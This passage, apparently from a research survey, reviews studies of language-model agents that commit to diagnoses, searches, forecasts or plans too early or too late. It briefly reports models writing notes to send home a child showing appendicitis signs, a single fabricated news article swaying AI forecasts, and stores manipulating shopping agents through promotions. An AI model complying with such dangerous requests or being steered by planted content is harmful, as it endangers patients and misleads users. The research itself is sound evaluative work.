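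The models had not stated a diagnosis before these final measurements, so they weren't defending an earlier answer. The results from Bruner and Potter's viewers raised the question of whether a bad start does harm only when it leads to a stated guess. Here, a bad start clearly did some harm without one.

### What the early answers missed

To test whether more evidence would have changed the early answers, Feng and colleagues reran every case in which a model had answered too soon, this time blocking any answer before the boundary. They removed blocked answers from the conversation, so it showed only that the model had waited. From the boundary onwards, the model could answer or keep waiting.

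| Model | Cases answered early | Correct originally | Correct with early answers blocked | Gain over all 1,050 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 522 | 32.6% | 76.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 69.4% | 7.9 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 178 | 45.5% | 77.0% | 5.3 points |

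Across all nine models, blocking turned 33% to 51% of these cases from failures into successes and lost a correct diagnosis in only 2% to 6%. The models could often reach the right diagnosis once they had the evidence, but they had committed without it. Blocking isn't a practical remedy, because it requires someone who already knows where the boundary is.

It also doesn't help models that wait too long. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models never answered in about a third of cases. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in 11% of cases but never answered in 60%, so its accuracy was 34%.

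Part of the cause seems to be that the model sees its own earlier decisions. After 20 turns, the conversation contains 20 decisions to wait, which may encourage the model to wait again. On a sample of 200 cases, Feng and colleagues showed the model all the patient's evidence but only its own last two decisions. The share of cases without an answer fell from 39.5% to 1.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 56% to 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. But DeepSeek's accuracy rose by only four points, so the change mostly turned its missing answers into wrong ones.

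### Exam questions without a right answer

Sometimes no further evidence is coming and the right response is to abstain. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether models would do this by removing the correct option from half the questions in two medical exam datasets. They allowed the models to abstain if no option was appropriate, and tried a safety prompt that encouraged them to abstain when uncertain.

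They then gave the models open-ended health questions and counted how often the models offered specific guidance when they should have asked for more information, urged the patient to seek care, or refused. Each entry gives the rate of inappropriate answers without and then with the safety prompt. The last column covers 191 questions that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers.

| Model | Exam questions (MedQA) | Open-ended questions | Questions written to mislead |
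|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The results on the second exam, AfriMed-QA, were similar. The safety prompt lowered the accuracy of four of the models by only about one percentage point on the questions that still had a right option. Accuracy on those questions fell more for Grok 3, which improved most.

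The exam questions only partly test whether a model notices missing evidence, because a question may describe the patient well enough to identify the disease, and the model then only has to see that the disease isn't on the list. The open-ended questions test this more directly. When a question lacked important context, the models answered inappropriately 73% to 96% of the time if it contained no sign of danger, and 5% to 36% of the time if it suggested an emergency. Handler and colleagues infer that the models respond to explicit signs of danger much better than to missing information. Language models judged the open-ended answers, using a scoring guide written by physicians.

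In one of the misleading questions, a five-year-old has three days of pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and other signs of appendicitis, and the user asks for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes both with and without the safety prompt, sometimes naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. More evidence would not have helped, since the question already contained enough information to show that the plan was dangerous.

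### Training on the exchange that settles the case

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model when to stop asking questions by training it on pairs of conversations that are the same except for one exchange. This avoids a problem with showing the model only conversations that stopped at the right time. Those conversations also tend to be long, so the model may learn to stop after a certain number of questions.

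The method starts with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each question and answer, a separate model (Llama-3.1-8B) tries 50 times to diagnose the patient from the conversation so far, and the share of correct attempts is the success rate. The method searches for an exchange that raises this rate by at least 50 percentage points.

Suppose the success rate is 20% after five exchanges. The doctor then asks when the chest pain comes on, the patient says it happens only in crowded shops, and the rate jumps to 80%. This conversation gets the label "stop". Next, GPT-4o replaces the last question with a different one, perhaps about family history. If the new version's success rate is below 30%, it gets the label "continue". Otherwise GPT-4o tries another question. The two conversations are equally long and nearly identical, so only the content of the last exchange can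 explain the different labels.

This produced about 1,950 conversations, half with each label. Liu and colleagues then added earlier parts of conversations, labeled "continue", until they had 4,780 examples, four-fifths of them with that label. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each decision, and the trained model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to produce the explanation before deciding. Qwen2.5-3B decides only when to stop, while another model asks the questions.

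Liu and colleagues compared the model trained with CaRT with a rule that always stops after that model's average number of questions. The CaRT model led to more correct diagnoses than the rule. The untrained model and a copy with ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as fixed rules set to their own averages, so their choice of when to stop added little. On skin diseases, which were not in the training data, the CaRT model kept a smaller advantage, and the other two did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

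Removing parts of the method showed that the paired conversations helped most. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model became more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. With the pairs, its tendency to stop jumped at the exchanges that raised the success rate. The explanations added a smaller gain and made the decisions less abrupt. Also asking the model to estimate its confidence brought no significant improvement.

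CaRT did worse with explanations than without them in another test, in which the model had to classify 102 conversations as sufficient or insufficient. The untrained model was right 57% of the time, CaRT without explanations 85%, and CaRT with explanations 66%. Liu and colleagues argue that explanations improve the model's internal representations, because a simple classifier trained on those representations did better on new conversations (77% against 65%). But that comparison used only about 30 conversations, too few to distinguish the two reliably.

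CaRT also defines enough evidence more narrowly than MedEVM does. Evidence is enough when one small model can make the diagnosis, and a stronger model might need fewer questions. Only 51 of the 261 main test conversations contained a jump of 50 points, so in most of them the evidence built up more gradually than in the training pairs. Liu and colleagues also dropped test conversations in which the success rate never reached 10%, so the results don't show what the model does when the decisive fact never comes up.

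### Checking the evidence before accepting a diagnosis

Feng and colleagues leave the model unchanged and place a program, the EVD-Harness, between its diagnosis and the final answer. Developers of search agents similarly enforce stopping rules from outside the model.

Each time new evidence arrives, the program adds it to a numbered record. It then retrieves reference pages about the candidate diagnoses. These pages explain which findings distinguish diseases that doctors often confuse. Feng and colleagues compiled them from case reports, excluding the sources of the test cases. The model uses the record and the pages to either propose a diagnosis or wait for more evidence.

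The same model, in a separate conversation, reviews each proposed diagnosis. This reviewer has to explain which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals, assess whether any missing information could change the choice, and quote the supporting evidence. The program checks that each quotation exactly matches the numbered record and allows one attempt to correct a bad one. It submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it, finds no important gap in the information, and has supplied at least one quotation, all of them valid. Otherwise, it waits for the next piece of evidence. The quotation check catches invented findings, but the reviewer can still misinterpret a real one.

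| Model | Correct | Answered early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

The harness also made the models much less sensitive to the order of the evidence. Shuffling the evidence changed 29% to 45% of outcomes without the harness and 1% to 5% with it. However, without the harness, Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 49.6% of cases in this experiment and 17.0% in the first, so the size of its improvement is uncertain.

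On 200 of the cases, Feng and colleagues removed the reference pages, the reviewer, or both. The table shows how often each version answered early.

| Model | Neither | Reviewer only | Reference pages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.5% | 47.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0% | 63.0% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 39.5% | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.5% | 46.5% | 27.0% | 20.5% |
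| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.5% | 9.0% | 18.0% | 15.0% |

For four of the five models, the reference pages prevented far more early answers than the reviewer did. A reviewer can't easily detect that a finding is missing without information about which findings separate two diseases. But the content of the pages may not be the whole reason, because randomly chosen pages also cut Qwen3.8-27B's early wrong answers, from 26.0% to 12.5%, though they raised its accuracy by only one point. The relevant pages cut early wrong answers to 3.5% and raised accuracy by 12.5 points.

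Most of Claude Opus 4.8's improvement came from ending its habit of waiting, rather than from checking the evidence. On the same 200 cases, it was right 37.5% of the time on its own. Its accuracy rose to 75.0% when the program only shortened the model's record of past decisions and changed the format of its responses, and to 86.5% with the complete harness, which added the reference pages and the reviewer. The first two changes slightly lowered accuracy in the other four models, so the pages and the reviewer account for all of their gain.

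The reviewer can reduce accuracy even when no more evidence is available. Feng and colleagues also ran the harness on ordinary diagnostic questions that provide all the information at once, and removing the reviewer while keeping the reference pages raised accuracy by 2 to 8 points in all five models. A rejected diagnosis counts as a wrong answer on these questions because the program can't collect more evidence and try again.

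## Search agents that stop too late or commit too soon

In the diagnostic benchmarks, nearly every request brought real information about the patient. An AI agent that searches for facts can't count on this. When a search index goes out of date or a retrieval program breaks, the tool often still returns text, but it is unrelated to the question. The agent then has to decide whether to search again or give up on the tool.

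### A search tool that fails

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that each required two facts from different articles. Each question came with ten paragraphs to search, two of which contained the facts. The agent had eight actions, each of which could be a search, a keyword lookup or an answer. If it used all eight without answering, it failed the question.

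The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' libraries. They ran every question under six conditions: the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, failed from the third result onwards, or recovered after one, two or three failures.

One useless result is weak evidence that a tool is broken. Suppose one tool in ten is permanently broken, and a working tool returns something useless 40% of the time because of a poor query. Each useless result multiplies the odds that the tool is broken by 1/0.4, or 2.5. The probability that it is broken is 22% after one useless result and 92% after five in a row. An agent that quits after the first useless result will abandon many working tools, and an agent that never quits will waste all its actions on a broken tool. A useful result shows that the tool is working, so the agent should restart its count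 of useless results.

### Stopping on the evidence or at the deadline

An agent that answers at its sixth action may have concluded that the tool is broken, or it may always answer at its sixth action. To distinguish these, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step. After five results, one history might contain five useless results, and another might contain a useful one followed by three useless ones. Their measure is

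Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

They averaged it over decisions after three to six results and excluded the last action because every agent has a reason to answer then. Δ is zero for an agent that stops at a fixed step or at the deadline, and positive for one that becomes more likely to stop as useless results accumulate. A negative Δ is harder to interpret because an agent that has already found something useful may have good reason to answer.

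A simpler test, which compares how often an agent answers after four or five failures with how often it answers after one or two, can be misleading. A simulated agent that always stopped at its sixth action scored +0.5 on that test, although it ignored the evidence.

### Judging correctly and searching anyway

After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful or useless, and did not show the reply to the original agent. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most models also called relevant paragraphs useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first appeared, but Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

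Most of the models rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282 and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on 1 of 284, although it got 114 of the 284 right when the software made it answer at that point.

The basic prompt may be part of the problem, because it didn't mention the limit on actions or the penalty for not answering. Without that information, an agent has little reason to stop searching. The researchers therefore tried giving the agents more information. Each entry below gives the average success rate over the six conditions, with Δ in percentage points in brackets.

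| Change | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% (−2) | 44.8% (−6) | 50.9% (−7) |
| Permission to answer from memory | 26.9% (−19) | 42.3% (−32) | 51.7% (+1) |
| Permission and a stated budget | 31.2% (−10) | 46.4% (−20) | 58.1% (0) |
| Permission and a stated rule to stop after five useless results | 26.7% (+9) | 43.9% (−18) | 52.6% (+8) |
| Running count of useless results | 26.6% (−14) | 42.6% (−15) | Not tested |
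| Rule enforced by software | 32.8% (+37) | 47.4% (+33) | 57.2% (+33) |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 33.7% (+27) | 47.8% (+20) | 57.8% (+19) |

Permission made Qwen3-8B answer earlier, but it did so regardless of the evidence. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

With a stated budget, the three smaller models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B) mostly waited for the deadline. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models typically answered questions with a broken tool at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many searches but succeeded no more often. Waiting for a known deadline is reasonable if searches are free, but wasteful if each one takes money or time. The models still waited even when the prompt put a price on each search.

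Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the stated rule, but Qwen3-8B did not. The smaller models also failed to stop based on the running count, so losing count can't have been their main problem.

Adding a backup search tool changed the models' behavior more. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, but Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. The Qwen3 models may therefore be less likely to stop searching than to abandon a particular tool.

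### Forcing the agent to answer

Under the enforced rule, the software removes the search actions after five results in a row are judged useless, so the agent can only answer. Like Wald's test, the rule accumulates evidence up to a threshold, but a useful result resets the count. The rule guarantees a positive Δ by design, so the success rate is a better test. It improved for all four open models and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. With a tool that failed throughout, Haiku's success rate rose from 0% to 38%.

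Much of the gain came from making the agent answer at all. The researchers also ran the rule on random judgments, with about the same share of "useless" verdicts as the real ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, real judgments beat random ones by 2.9 percentage points, less than half of the rule's total gain of 6.4. A simple program that checked how many words a result shared with the question worked about as well as the model's own judgments.

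The threshold of five also suited tools that recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7% because it forced an answer just before the tool started working.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence without any added instruction. Because the researchers had not saved most of its judgments, they compared its behavior with a tool that failed from the start and one that failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start. It answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool failed throughout, but the unaided model used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. The rule raised its success with a broken tool from 40% to 51%, but its average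 over the six conditions rose only from 63.2% to 65.3%, which could be chance.

Letting a model reason can turn late stopping into early stopping. When its tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with reasoning on, compared with 11% with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

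### Following one direction

Agents with working tools also search too long or commit too soon. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) reports that Search-R1, an agent trained to search, made 27.3% of its searches when it could already answer correctly. On ten of 200 questions, further searching replaced a right answer with a wrong one. *HALT* (2026) describes a smaller agent that stopped before its evidence covered the question in 51% to 79% of cases, depending on the test. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a similar figure, 76.5%, for agents trained with reinforcement learning.

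An agent that keeps searching can still commit too soon if it investigates only one possibility. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced failed runs of research agents to the first mistake from which the agents didn't recover. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test with hard-to-find answers, began while the agent was still choosing a direction, compared with only about 6% on GAIA, another test of research agents.

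They then measured the share of an agent's searches that investigated a specific candidate, and its switching rate, which is the number of times it changed direction divided by its number of searches. An agent that makes five searches about one person, three about another and two more about the first switches twice in ten searches, a rate of 0.2. On BrowseComp, runs that focused on specific candidates but rarely switched succeeded 25% of the time, and runs that switched often but searched vaguely succeeded 26% of the time. Runs that focused on specific candidates and switched often did best. This is a correlation, so frequent switching may partly be a sign that a search is going well.

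The proposed remedy, HypoSearch, generates up to five hypotheses, runs a separate limited search for each, and compares the evidence before answering. On a small version of BrowseComp, it raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer already gave 58.3%, so most of the gain came from searching several times. HypoSearch more clearly reduced the number of tool calls, making about 133 per question with the model Kimi-K25, compared with about 205 for five full searches.

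### What comes first

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, produced both persistence and premature commitment in one set of experiments. They used invented facts so models couldn't answer from memory. To test persistence, they compared how each agent behaved when given a history of ten fruitless search steps and when given an equally long neutral history. The fruitless history reduced the likelihood of changing strategy by 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and 15 points for Claude Opus 5, but had no effect on MiniMax M2.5.

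In one test of premature commitment, researchers swapped the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first raised Opus 5's rate of backing the wrong answer by 26 percentage points. All of its mistakes came from runs in which it never opened the document supporting the right answer, so opening it might have prevented them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that document in 193 of 200 runs and still backed the wrong answer in 69% of those. The agents had only three tool calls each, so the effect may be smaller when they can search longer.

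*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that run experiments to diagnose a fault. In 91% of sessions, the agent committed to a diagnosis after running an experiment that could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, but the diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions. Such agents need to get better at using their evidence before gathering more will help.

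A website can also exploit an agent that stops early. In Li, Epperson and colleagues' *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shopped in simulated online stores for the one product that best met a user's request. The largest store had 2,112 products on 88 pages. With neutral rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 90% of the time. When the store promoted other products, the model stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and never bought the best one. Software that made the model define the user's goal before browsing and check its choice before buying raised its success rate to 80%.

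### Hidden states that converge early

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of early commitment in a model's hidden states. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the hidden states at the same step across runs. On questions where the hidden states were more alike at the fourth step, the runs also varied less in length (correlation −0.35). Similarity at the first two steps was not related to variation in length.

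This doesn't establish that the agents committed too soon. Runs that find the same documents tend to have similar hidden states, and the similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better (−0.63). The relationship disappeared on hard questions. The hidden states were also about as similar when the model was consistently wrong as when it was usually right. Because the experiment compares separate runs, it can't show that an agent stuck to an early interpretation within a single run.

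*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks individual decisions. Models changed their preferred action six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through their reasoning. Early preferences are therefore often temporary, but much of the reasoning comes after the model has settled.

### Tempting early solutions

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three search tasks in which mediocre solutions are easy to find. In the first, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In the second, it searches a tree of hidden rewards where some branches start well and then stop improving. In the third, it sets 15 true-or-false variables, and most of the score depends on setting four of them to the right combination.

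The model can make 48 queries and is scored on the best value it finds, as a share of the maximum. The researchers compared the model with short programs that explore widely before concentrating on promising areas.

| Method | Curve | Tree | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run of 48 queries | 72% | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 queries | 75% | 94% | 76% |
| Simple program, 48 queries | 97% | 96% | 84% |

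Splitting the budget into four short runs greatly helped GPT-5 on the tree, probably because each fresh start gave it another chance to enter a good branch. One long run can in principle make all the same queries, so splitting can't beat the best single-run strategy. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in these tests, but more reasoning didn't consistently help its smaller versions. Regularly replacing the history with a summary that pointed out unexplored areas raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the curve from 33% to as much as 62%.

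### Invented market data

All these agents could have reached a better answer with the evidence available to them. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) instead tests a model on questions that no available observation can settle, such as whether Bitcoin's price will be higher in 30 days. The model could forecast the direction and give a probability, search the web for current information, or tell the client that the outcome is unpredictable. Aggarwal treats declining to forecast as the correct response and any forecast as a commitment.

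On 40 such questions, twelve models made a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators. The forecasts made with the full panel were less accurate than always giving a probability of 50%, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

To test whether the panel's content mattered, Aggarwal replaced its numbers with the same asset's figures from another date, keeping them consistent with one another. The experiment used 24 market events.

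| Information shown | Forecasts made |
|---|---|
| Price and a few figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real | 37.6% |
| Full panel, false indicators but real prices | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number false | 36.8% |

A model could not detect the substitution, so it would be expected to treat real and false numbers alike. But the result suggests that the useful signal in the real panel, if any, was probably not why models made more forecasts when they saw it. In a related test of seven models, the forecast rate rose from 0% with no indicators to 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

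The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 made forecasts 4.2% of the time with a few figures, 62.5% with the real panel and 70.8% with false indicators. Four models never made a forecast, though one of them mostly gave unreadable responses. Three others nearly always made one. These differences also depended on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made forecasts on 45.8% of the real panels here but on none of the unpredictable questions in another set.

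The word "commitment" also makes the result sound stronger than it is, because most forecasts were close to 50%. Counting only forecasts at least 15 percentage points from 50% lowers the rate with the full panel in the first experiment from 54.0% to 7.5%. A client who hears "52%" learns almost nothing but isn't badly misled.

As with the failing search tool, the models could often make the right judgment but didn't act on it, though here a prompt helped considerably. When Aggarwal told them to decide first whether the outcome could be known, forecasts with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough lowered them only to 47.6%. The models could also read the data, since they were 99.9% accurate on questions that the panel did settle.

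False evidence is more dangerous when someone chooses it to push a forecast in a particular direction. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes such an attack, in which a single made-up news article changed AI systems' forecasts. The attack covered 183 stock questions and 308 prediction-market questions.

Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline unpredictable questions, using 540 invented cases that were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. After training, the model made no forecasts on the original 40 questions and still answered questions that the data could settle. But the training was fragile. When the required format left no room for reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. One model trained on a slightly smaller set of cases gave forecasts for all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and the weather.

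## Planning agents that must ask people for missing facts

An agent that schedules drivers or nurses can often get facts missing from its records by asking a colleague who knows them, whereas nobody could have told Aggarwal's models what Bitcoin would cost in 30 days. Each question takes up someone's time, so the agent has to work out which missing facts could change its plan.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in routing, scheduling, staffing and other areas. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An *operator*, played by a person or a language model, has facts missing from the records, such as that a truck broke down this morning or that a nurse's certificate has lapsed. The agent can question the operator and run an optimisation program before it submits a plan. If the operator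 rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, but it is told that the first plan is the one that counts, so it has a reason to ask questions before submitting.

The operator sends at most 15 messages. The agent can learn a fact only by asking about a particular vehicle, person or other item, because asking for all the remaining constraints at once would make the task too easy.

### What it can cost not to know

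In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. The records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but the operator knows that today's deadline is 10:00.

A solver can calculate how much this fact matters. A plan that breaks a rule has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it is worse than the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the shortest plan for an 11:40 return is 100 km long and the shortest plan for a 10:00 return is 135.3 km. The 100 km plan has a loss of 1 if the vehicle is really due at 10:00. The longer plan works either way, but if the vehicle is really due at 11:40, it is 35.3% longer than necessary. An agent that can't find out which deadline applies should therefore choose the longer plan if it wants to limit its worst loss, which is then 0.353. This is the fact's *regret*:

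regret = minₓ max { loss of plan x if the fact is false, loss of plan x if it is true }

Unlike the value of information, regret can be calculated without a probability that the fact is true. But it still puts an upper limit on the value of information. The safe plan's regret is never more than 0.353, so knowing the deadline can't improve the expected result by more than that, however likely the earlier deadline is.

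Regret depends on what else the agent knows. Tang and colleagues calculate it once for an agent that has only the records and once for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts.

| Hidden fact | Regret with only the records | Regret with all other facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

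The deadline for vehicle 1 matters a lot at first but hardly matters once the agent knows the other facts, because they already force a plan almost as long as the one that meets the deadline. The ride limit seems to make no difference when the agent has only the records, since at least one of the shortest plans already keeps every ride under 25 minutes. Once the agent takes the other facts into account, keeping to the limit makes the best plan 14.1% longer. An agent that used only the records to assess each question separately would never ask about the ride limit, just as the bridge drone that looked one photograph ahead never took the second one.

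Knowing the deadline for vehicle 2 does not change the best plan, even though that deadline seems just as important as vehicle 1's. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a *twin*. The benchmark has 95 twins and 131 facts that matter. In a task about blending candy, asking for the true price of glucose syrup also gains nothing, because the price cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged.

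A fact with low regret can still be dangerous to overlook, because regret measures the loss of an agent that knows the fact is in doubt and plans for both possibilities. An agent that knew everything else but trusted the recorded 11:40 return would submit the shortest plan for that time, which brings vehicle 1 back too late and has a loss of 1. A plan less than 1% longer would have avoided this.

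### Four models that plan too soon

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a language model as the operator. They also gave each model all the facts at the start to measure how well it could plan when nothing was missing.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| First plan unworkable | 58% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
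| Average loss, first plan | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Average loss, all facts given | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Decisive facts learned before first plan | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| Twins learned before first plan | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |
| Last plan unworkable | 42% | 44% | 44% | 58% |

When the models had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. The models obtained decisive facts only slightly more often than worthless ones. A typical task has three decisive facts, and missing even one can make the plan fail.

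Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins. When there are hundreds of flights or clients to ask about, a model has to use its plan to decide which questions matter, and these models showed little sign of doing so.

Rejection helped every model, but the improvement is weak evidence of how well a model asks questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost none, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after it revised its plans. A rejection is an observation, since it shows that something is wrong and often which part of the plan to fix. The benchmark doesn't penalize rejections, but a real dispatcher might learn that a plan is unworkable only after the vans have left.

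### How people answer

Nineteen people also played the operator, in 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. Tang and colleagues compared them with an ordinary simulated operator, a language model that had the facts and the rules for answering. People wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters instead of 35. The largest difference was in replies to wrong plans. In 43% of these, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for the simulated operator. An agent tested against the simulated operator therefore gets corrections that it would often have to ask a person for.

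The researchers therefore built CalOp, a simulated operator that accepts, rejects, hints and corrects about as often as people do. It withholds the correcting fact 48% of the time. The results in the table come from runs with CalOp.

CalOp may make the first plans look worse than they would be with people. DeepSeek's first plan was unworkable in 33% of the sessions with people, but on 16 of 24 tasks (67%) with CalOp. Those 24 tasks include the 22 that people saw. Tang and colleagues compared CalOp's replies and the quality of the final plans with the human sessions, but not the quality of the first plans. Other differences could also explain the gap. For example, the people had an optional helper that pointed out which fact a question was about, and the planner used a different solver. The main finding still holds with people, since 33% is well above the 6% of first plans that were unworkable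 when the planner had all the facts from the start.

### Working out what a question is worth

The models in Ask2Decide had a solver for making plans but no method for choosing questions. Dong and colleagues add one in which a language model estimates the quantities in the bridge calculation.

The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, or each disease the patient might have. It then proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply under each possibility, which gives the probability of each answer, and estimates how each answer would change its probabilities. A program uses these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, then subtracts a fixed penalty for taking the user's time. The agent asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise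 it acts.

In one example, each question subtracts 0.05 from the agent's score, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a correctly guessed animal adds 1. After nine medical questions, the model assigned a 90% probability to irritable bowel syndrome, so an agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped and been wrong. The value-of-information agent continued because another question still had an estimated value of 0.70, and it correctly diagnosed constipation after the thirteenth question. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions, at only 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold agent needed 17 questions to reach the same answer.

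Dong and colleagues compared the method with asking fixed numbers of questions, using confidence thresholds, and never asking. The scores combine Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the animal and medical games.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
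| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The comparison favors the alternatives, because the researchers chose the best one for each cost after seeing the scores, while the value-of-information agent needed no tuning. However, the size of the agent's advantage is uncertain: at a cost of 0.05, it is 1.36 in one set of results and 0.26 in another for the same model and games. With GPT-4.1, the method was slightly better than the alternatives at choosing flights and about equal to them at online shopping.

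The language model supplies all the probabilities, which were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. The last two rows of the table suggest that wrong estimates can make the agent do worse than if it never asked. An agent that asks only when it expects to gain should, on average, do at least as well as one that never asks. At a cost of 0.20 it did worse, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss facts like the ride limit that matter only in combination.

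### When the user can correct a mistake

Asking first is less valuable if the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a method called REVOIR, which simulates two futures. In one, the agent asks a question, hears the answer and acts. In the other, it acts at once, and the user either accepts the result or corrects it. The agent asks only if asking has the higher expected value after subtracting the user's effort in each future.

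REVOIR uses a language model to propose several descriptions of what the user might want, so it doesn't need a fixed list of possibilities. The model scores how well each description fits the conversation, and REVOIR uses these scores as probabilities. A language model also rates each possible action against each description.

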